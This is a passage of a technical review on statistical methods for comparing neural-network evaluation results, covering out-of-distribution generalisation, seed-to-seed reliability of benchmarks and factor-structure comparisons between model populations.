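| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2.60 |

Training pushes *w* towards 0.8, where the in-distribution error is lowest. Across the five networks, in-distribution error correlates 0.99 with error after the mild shift and −0.68 with error after the severe one. Accuracy after the severe shift also peaks, as Teney and colleagues saw, because a little reliance on the spurious feature helps and more hurts. Error after the mild shift rises slightly at the end of its column, much like the yearbook results, where a small trade-off appeared only among the most accurate networks.

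The sign of the relation therefore depends on the range of networks in the study as well as the shift. Under the severe shift, the relation would be positive among networks with *w* between 0 and 0.2 and negative among networks with *w* between 0.4 and 0.8, even though the same equation describes them all.

Teney and colleagues order the possible patterns by the size of the shift, and describe this ordering as informal. A small shift gives a rising line. With a larger shift, the training data no longer determine which features a network should use, so the points form a vertical line, a falling line or no clear pattern. After an extreme shift, the line is flat because no network does well out-of-distribution.

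Researchers who think accuracy outside the training distribution normally rises with accuracy inside it still have a reply. Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra argued in 2020 that the two accuracies fall on a line when each image is about equally likely to appear in both kinds of data and a model is seldom right where a more accurate model is wrong. On their account, the earlier studies found rising lines because most benchmarks have mild shifts, and sampling more seeds and epochs would not have changed that. The same dense sampling found a mostly positive relation in the readmission records, which supports this explanation.

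The preprint abstracts are harder to explain this way, because they also differ from the training data only in time period, yet they showed a clear trade-off between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution. Without a separate measure of how severe a shift is, the explanation risks becoming circular, because a shift could be called mild just because the two accuracies rose together.

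Mania and Sra's second condition also explains why a population of seeds might behave differently from a population of models. It amounts to assuming a single scale of difficulty, where stronger models succeed on everything that weaker ones do. That may be roughly true of a weak and a strong model, but it can't be true of Summers and Dinneen's networks, which had nearly equal accuracy and disagreed on a tenth of the test images.

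In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) accept that on most benchmarks, networks with higher accuracy inside the training distribution also have higher accuracy outside it, but they treat this as a fault in the benchmarks. They derive the conditions under which a distribution shift exposes a network's reliance on spurious features, and show that this relationship disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed it. A strong correlation between the two accuracies may therefore reflect the choice of test as much as any property of the networks.

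### Memorised mistakes

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, flipped a share of the labels at random and trained each network until it fit every training label. The out-of-distribution test had no wrong labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Across networks, accuracy inside and outside the training distribution rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when more were.

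A repeat of the experiment used more than 400 networks on satellite images, in which the region partly predicted the label. The relation between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution was positive when the labels were correct and negative when networks had memorised many wrong ones. When networks hadn't fully memorised the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early, the relation was positive but weaker.

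The likely mechanism is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the image. Relying on these details does little harm on data similar to the training set, but it can cause many errors when a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, in which the minimum out-of-distribution error rises with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. In their simulations, more training data doesn't help, because if the share of wrong labels stays constant, the number to memorise grows.

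For checkpoints, this means that accuracy inside and outside the training distribution could rise together for most of a run and diverge once memorisation begins. The gain from early stopping on Camelyon17 fits this pattern, although nobody has shown that wrong labels are the cause there. A factor analysis that pooled early and late checkpoints would average over two different relations between the accuracies.

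### Agreement between copies of one base model

For networks trained from scratch, earlier work found that when accuracies lie on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks do too, with the same slope and intercept. Researchers call this agreement-on-the-line. Because measuring agreement doesn't require the correct answers, researchers can use the line to predict a network's accuracy on unlabelled data.

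*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests whether the pattern holds among fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model. The study used CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and two language models, GPT-2 and OPT. It varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights of the new last layer, the order of the training examples, or which tenth of the training data each copy received.

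Only the starting weights reliably produced matching lines. With the other two sources, the copies agreed almost as often on unfamiliar data as on ordinary data, even though they were less accurate on the unfamiliar data. They made the same mistakes, presumably inherited from the pretrained model. The table gives the average percentage error when the researchers used agreement to predict out-of-distribution performance.

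| Source of randomness | Corrupted photographs | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Language inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the last layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the training data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Choice of training data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

The researchers also trained copies for different numbers of epochs because copies with equal in-distribution accuracy can't form a line. The differences in accuracy came largely from the number of epochs, and the disagreements came from the random choices.

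McCoy and colleagues varied both the starting weights and the data order. Shuffling only the data would produce just as many models, but with much less independent variation among them.

### Opposite trends inside one test set

Accuracy on a whole out-of-distribution test set can hide images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, with varied architectures, pretraining and settings. They searched each out-of-distribution test set for the images on which accuracy correlated most negatively with in-distribution accuracy.

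| Dataset | Correlation on the full test set | Correlation on the selected images | Selected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife at a new location | 0.89 | −0.77 | about 16% |
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 0.86 | −0.60 | about 77% |

A search for negative correlations will always find some by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one set of models and calculated the correlations with another. The correlation was still negative, though its strength differed, when the two sets contained different architecture families. Random selections of images kept the strong positive correlation, and the most difficult images gave a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result. The size of the selected group varied greatly between datasets, and in one collection of drawings and photographs only about 6% of the images gave a clearly negative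 correlation.

In factor terms, these images load with the opposite sign from the rest of the test. The same may be true of images in other out-of-distribution tests, and a researcher who correlates only total scores would miss it.

The direction of the correlation also depended on which models were tested. Salaudeen and colleagues gave the selected images to vision-language models such as CLIP, which can classify images without any training on the task. Across these models, accuracy on the selected chest X-rays correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on the in-distribution images, whereas the correlation for the same images was strongly negative in another population. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models avoid spurious features. None of these models had been trained specifically on the in-distribution images, so both sets may have been equally unfamiliar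 to them. The datasets are public, so both sets could also have been in the models' training data.

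## Testing whether two factor structures match

Suppose a researcher gives the same eight tests to 100 different models and to 100 networks that differ only in their seed, then runs a factor analysis on each group. The two sets of loadings will differ even if the underlying structure is the same, because each score includes some random error and each group is only a sample. A test of whether the structures match has to account for both sources of variation.

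### How noise weakens a correlation

Spearman worked out the effect of noise in 1904. Psychologists call it attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests both have a reliability of 0.05, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.04.

A reliability of 0.05 is realistic for models that differ only in their random seed. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their lead on the first half was almost entirely luck.

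Jordan also estimated the true spread, meaning the spread in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. If a network's success on one image had no connection with its success on any other, the variance of its total score would follow from the variances of the single images. Any variance beyond that must come from networks that are better or worse on many images at once. With *n* images,

true variance = *n*/(*n* − 1) × (variance of test accuracy − sum of the single-image variances / *n*²)

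Dividing this estimate by the variance of test accuracy gives exactly Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that psychologists have long used for exams. A researcher can therefore calculate it for any benchmark whose results include each network's answer to each question.

The table gives Jordan's estimates in percentage points, with the reliability calculated from them.

| Networks that differ only in their seed | Observed SD | True SD | Reliability |
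|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.08 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERT-large, same task | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 |

After 64 epochs, the CIFAR-10 networks hardly differ in overall skill. For one pair of test images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two successes were unrelated, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. Among all pairs of test images, only five had a gap of more than two percentage points between the expected and actual rates.

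After four epochs, by contrast, some seeds really were better than others on images in general. This fits the idea that seeds differ more in how fast they learn than in what they finally learn. However, Jordan's short runs were complete training runs with their own schedule, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run might behave differently.

High reliability doesn't guarantee useful variation. Accuracy can differ by more than 15 points between fine-tuned copies of BERT-large, which suggests that some runs failed. Failed runs are enough to create a general factor.

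A researcher can correct for noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but this works badly when reliability is low. If both reliabilities are 0.05, a chance correlation of 0.1 becomes 2, which is impossible. Asking more questions is better, because the variance due to luck is inversely proportional to their number. The 64-epoch networks would need a test of about 780,000 images to reach a reliability of 0.8.

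Another option is to use unfamiliar test data, on which seeds differ more. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet with different seeds and tested them on five sets of images. The true standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a newer set collected to resemble them. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and 0.257 on sketches.

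Accuracy on the renditions and accuracy on the sketches correlated at 0.37, and Jordan suggests that this is because both sets contain many sketch-like images. No other pair had a correlation above 0.1 in absolute value. Sketches and ObjectNet correlated at about 0.03, and even if both tests had a reliability of only 0.25, the true correlation would be about 0.13. The first principal component of the five tests would explain a little over 27% of the variance, compared with a little over 20% for unrelated tests. This looks like one narrow factor for recognising drawings, with no sign of a general factor.

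The correlation between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 illustrates attenuation. The two sets are meant to measure the same ability, but their reliabilities across seeds are only about 0.08 and 0.07. Even a perfect true correlation would therefore appear as about 0.08, and Jordan found no statistically significant correlation between them.

### Benchmarks with enough signal

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used signal-to-noise ratios to measure how well 30 benchmarks separate language models. A benchmark's signal is the gap between the best and worst model divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average score.

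This ratio can be roughly converted to a reliability. Heineman and colleagues calculated it for the 25 DataDecide recipes at 1B weights. The gap between the best and worst of 25 normally distributed values is about 3.9 standard deviations on average, so a ratio of 3.9 means that the models differ by no more than the noise. The table gives the ratios for some benchmarks. The last column is based on the probability each model gives to the text of the correct answer, instead of on whether it answers correctly.

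| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Rough reliability across recipes | Ratio, probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 27.9 | 0.98 | 61.8 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 11.8 | 0.89 | 14.9 |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 9.8 | 0.84 | 35.9 |
| Harder science questions (ARC Challenge) | 6.6 | 0.65 | 44.8 |
| Practical common sense (PIQA) | 4.2 | 0.13 | 8.8 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 2.0 | 0 | 41.8 |
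| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 1.9 | 0 | 88.6 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 1.2 | 0 | 7.0 |

With the usual scores, a factor analysis of these networks would find that mathematics and coding correlate with nothing, whatever the true structure. The estimates in the third column are also too high, because a network's luck on particular questions partly carries over from one checkpoint to the next, and this measure of noise does not include that part. The reliabilities would be even lower across seeds of one recipe, where the real differences are smaller.

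The probability score makes nearly all the benchmarks more reliable, but it may change what they measure. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may give the answer options, right and wrong, a high total probability only because it has seen text on the subject. If some recipes contain more of every kind of text that benchmarks draw on, probability scores could produce a stronger general factor than correct answers do. A careful study would run the analysis with both scores.

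Averaging a network's scores over its last few checkpoints removes some noise with little extra computation. A larger benchmark isn't always better, since Heineman and colleagues found that 16 well-chosen MMLU subjects separated the models better than the full benchmark. Ten of the 20 subjects known to have errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

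Heineman and colleagues also trained and released 20 extra networks with 1B weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks on which scores varied most across these seeds were also the ones on which a single network's score varied most between checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86 for the two kinds of seed). Researchers can therefore use one ordinary training run to predict which benchmarks will be noisiest across seeds.

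### How many seeds a comparison needs

Correlations estimated from few test takers are uncertain, even when the scores are perfectly reliable. The table shows the range that contains 95% of observed correlations, for two values of the true correlation. The last column gives the approximate share of variance that the first principal component of eight unrelated tests explains by chance.

| Test takers | True correlation 0 | True correlation 0.8 | First component of eight unrelated tests |
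|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.63 to 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 35% |
| 25 | −0.40 to 0.40 | 0.59 to 0.91 | 25% |
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 20% |
| 1,000 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 14% |

With ten seeds, as for one model size in PolyPythias, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value of either 0 or 0.8. Eight tests also give 28 pairwise correlations, so one or two will probably fall outside the 95% range by chance.

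Noisy test scores increase the number of seeds needed to detect a difference between correlations. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 across models and truly correlate at 0.5 across seeds. With perfectly reliable scores, a researcher would detect the difference about three times in four using 25 seeds. If both tests had a reliability of 0.5 across seeds, the expected correlation between their scores would be 0.25, compared with 0.40 if the true correlation were 0.8. Detecting that smaller difference equally often would take about 240 seeds. Writing more questions to make the tests more reliable is usually far cheaper than training more than 200 extra networks.

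### Comparing two sets of loadings

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the usual measure of how similar two factors are. If *x* and *y* are the loadings of the same tests in two populations,

φ = Σ*xy* / √(Σ*x*² × Σ*y*²)

The coefficient is 1 if one set of loadings is a positive multiple of the other, −1 if it is a negative multiple and 0 if the two sets are unrelated in this sense. By a common convention, factors count as the same at 0.95 or more and as fairly similar from 0.85 to 0.94. Here are three invented sets of loadings.

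| Test | Different models | Seeds, same factor but weaker | Seeds, different factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.1 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Science | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.1 |

The loadings in the third column are exactly half of those in the second, so the coefficient is 1. For the last column, the sum of products is 0.54 − 0.08 + 0.40 + 0.07 = 0.93, and the two sums of squares are 2.58 and 0.63. The coefficient is therefore 0.93 / √(2.58 × 0.63) = 0.73, which counts as a different factor by the convention.

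The coefficient ignores the overall size of the loadings, so it suits comparisons with a population in which the general factor simply varies less. This holds exactly only if the scores stay in percentage points. Standardising the scores within each population shrinks some loadings more than others, because the share of variance specific to each test differs between tests.

Some studies of language models already use the coefficient. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compares the factors from a full set of models with those from 70% of them, to check that the structure doesn't depend on which models are in the sample. It reports the result as an angle whose cosine is the coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.95 corresponds to about 18 degrees and 0.85 to about 32. The same calculation would work for comparing factors from a set of models with factors from a set of seeds.

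However, the conventional thresholds are too easy to meet for general factors, because two sets of positive loadings always look fairly similar. If the loadings in both populations average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the coefficient will be around 0.90 even if the loadings in one population are unrelated to those in the other. If they average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.08, it will be around 0.99. Loadings across models are often this uniform, as in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*.

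A researcher can choose a threshold for the coefficient by measuring what chance would produce. Randomly reassigning one population's loadings to different tests many times shows how high the coefficient gets when the patterns are unrelated. Splitting the seeds into random halves and comparing them shows how high it gets when the structure is the same and only the sample differs. A coefficient between models and seeds is informative only if it can be placed between these two limits. If the limits are close together, the tests are too similar or there are too few seeds to tell whether the structures match.

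Another check uses prediction, as Schmiedek and colleagues did with people. The researcher applies the weights of the first principal component across models to the seeds' scores, measures how much of the variance among seeds the weighted sum captures, and then compares that with the share captured by weights derived from the seeds themselves. For a fair comparison, the seeds' own weights should be derived from one half of the seeds and tested on the other half, since a component always fits its own sample best.

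### Fitting both levels at once

Multilevel factor analysis estimates the structure between recipes and the structure among seeds in one model. It treats a network's score on a test as

score = test average + *L*ᵣ × recipe's factor + recipe's residual + *L*ₛ × seed's factor + seed's residual

where *L*ᵣ is the test's loading across recipes and *L*ₛ its loading across seeds.

The researcher fits this model twice, once letting the loadings differ between the two levels and once requiring each test to have the same loading at both. The restricted version still allows the factor itself to vary much less among seeds than among recipes. With eight tests and one factor, it has seven fewer numbers to adjust, so it always fits somewhat worse. The standard comparison doubles the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of fit. If the loadings are equal, the result exceeds 14.1 in 5% of large samples.

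This is the most direct test of whether the two structures match, since a weaker factor among seeds doesn't count against equality. But a small difference in fit doesn't prove a match. With few seeds or noisy tests, the restricted version will pass almost regardless of whether the structures match, so the researcher should also report how different the loadings could be without the test detecting it. The researcher should also check that one factor is enough at each level, since two factors among seeds and one among recipes would already be a mismatch.

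Medical researchers have begun to treat seeds as a separate source of variance for the simpler question of whether one method beats another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add a term for each method's seed variance to the usual margin of error. If seeds shift each method's accuracy by a standard deviation of 1 point, a 1-point lead has roughly a 24% chance of favoring the worse method even with an unlimited number of test cases, because adding cases reduces only the error from the choice of cases.

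Sanchez and colleagues took their seed variances from tests of 16 to 188 cases, and Jordan's results suggest that much of the spread on tests this small comes from chance on particular cases. If so, their term counts some of that noise twice. Sanchez and colleagues expect the variance to shrink on larger test sets.

### A rough comparison from published numbers

Nobody seems to have published a factor analysis of ability scores across seeds or checkpoints alongside one across models. The recent factor analyses of language models, including Kearns's, all analyze scores across different models. Average correlations still allow a rough comparison.

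If *k* tests all correlate at *r* with one another, the first principal component explains this share of their variance:

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

The component is then the average of the standardised scores. The variance of that average is the sum of *k* variances of 1 and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *r*, divided by *k*². When the correlations are unequal, using their mean in the formula gives a lower bound on the variance the component captures, because the component's weights capture at least as much as equal weights do.

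Across different models, Krakauer's eight benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.82, so the share is (1 + 7 × 0.82) / 8, or 84%. Across seeds, the best published set of correlations comes from twelve stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues ran on 100 BERT classifiers. They report the 66 correlations to one decimal place, and the mean is between 0.15 and 0.17.

| Population | Tests | Mean correlation | Share of first component |
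|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer's models | 8 | 0.82 | 84% |
| D'Amour and colleagues' seeds | 12 | 0.15 to 0.17 | 22% to 24% |
| The same seeds, if there were 8 tests | 8 | 0.15 to 0.17 | 26% to 27% |
| Unrelated tests, 100 networks | 12 | 0 | about 14% |

The gap is large and has several possible explanations. Noise alone is unlikely to explain it. To turn a true correlation of 0.82 into 0.15, the tests would need an average reliability of about 0.18, and the pairs of near-identical stress tests suggest reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.8. A smaller spread in the general factor among seeds could explain the whole gap. If the factor's variance among seeds were about 4% of its variance across models and nothing else changed, the correlations would drop from 0.82 to 0.15.

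The populations compared also differ in much more than the source of variation. Krakauer compared major releases on broad benchmarks, while D'Amour and colleagues compared classifiers for one language task on altered versions of that task. Krakauer's figure also depends on the choice of benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder general-knowledge exam that is not among the eight, correlated only 0.04 with the coding benchmark HumanEval.

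Seed studies also disagree with one another, since the PolyPythias model sizes without failed runs showed a general factor about as large as the one across different models. A study comparing populations has to hold the tests, network size and scoring fixed and vary only the source of the differences between models.

### A nested analysis of DataDecide

DataDecide comes closest to meeting these conditions. It covers 14 network sizes, from 4M to 1B weights, but only the 1B networks finished training with all three seeds. At the smaller sizes, the second and third runs stopped early to save money. The analysis would therefore use the 75 finished 1B networks, three for each of the 25 recipes, in five steps:

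1. Score all 75 networks on every test, and average the three networks of each recipe.
2. Subtract each recipe's average from the scores of its three networks. Multiply the deviations for each pair of tests, add up the products over all 75 networks and divide by 50, the number of independent deviations. This gives the covariance among seeds.
3. Calculate the covariance of the 25 recipe averages, then subtract a third of the covariance among seeds, which remains in any average of three. This gives the covariance between recipes.
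4. Use the answers to single questions to estimate how much of each test's variance among seeds is luck, as Jordan did, and remove it.
5. Fit the two-level factor model with free loadings and with equal loadings, and compare the fits.

For example, if each recipe has three seeds, the recipe averages on reading and coding have a covariance of 2.1, and the seeds within a recipe have a covariance of 0.3, then the covariance between recipes is 2.1 − 0.3/3, or 2.0.

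An unrelated pair of tests would show a correlation between about −0.28 and 0.28 among the seeds, and between about −0.40 and 0.40 among the recipes. The recipes give less precise estimates, and they are also less independent than recipes from 25 separate companies would be. Three of them mix two other data sources in different proportions, and several differ only in which documents a quality filter removed. The 20 extra networks from Heineman and colleagues could narrow the range for seeds to about ±0.24 if seeds vary in the same way under their recipe.

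The bigger obstacle is reliability. Magnusson and colleagues report that the standard deviation between seeds reaches 2 points of accuracy for some recipes on most tests. With only three runs per recipe, the largest of 25 such estimates will be about twice the typical value by chance alone, so the usual standard deviation is probably nearer 1 point. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance in which questions each network gets right can produce a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points even if the networks don't really differ. If real differences had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the reliability could be as low as 0.09 with 1,000 questions but would be at least 0.67 with 20,000.

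Writing new questions takes far fewer resources than training the networks, which took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors. Because the networks are public, any group could write much longer tests, add tests on unfamiliar data, and run them on all 75.

The tests are also limited. The published scores cover ten multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, and the networks do little better than chance on one of them, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. For coding, the probability of the correct answer separates the recipes at small sizes where accuracy does not. Magnusson and colleagues also tried two mathematics benchmarks, but neither kind of score from small networks predicted which recipe would have the best accuracy at 1B weights. A nested analysis of DataDecide could test whether science knowledge and common sense share a factor across seeds as they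 do across recipes. To include mathematical reasoning, researchers would need several seeds of larger networks under several recipes, which no public suite has.
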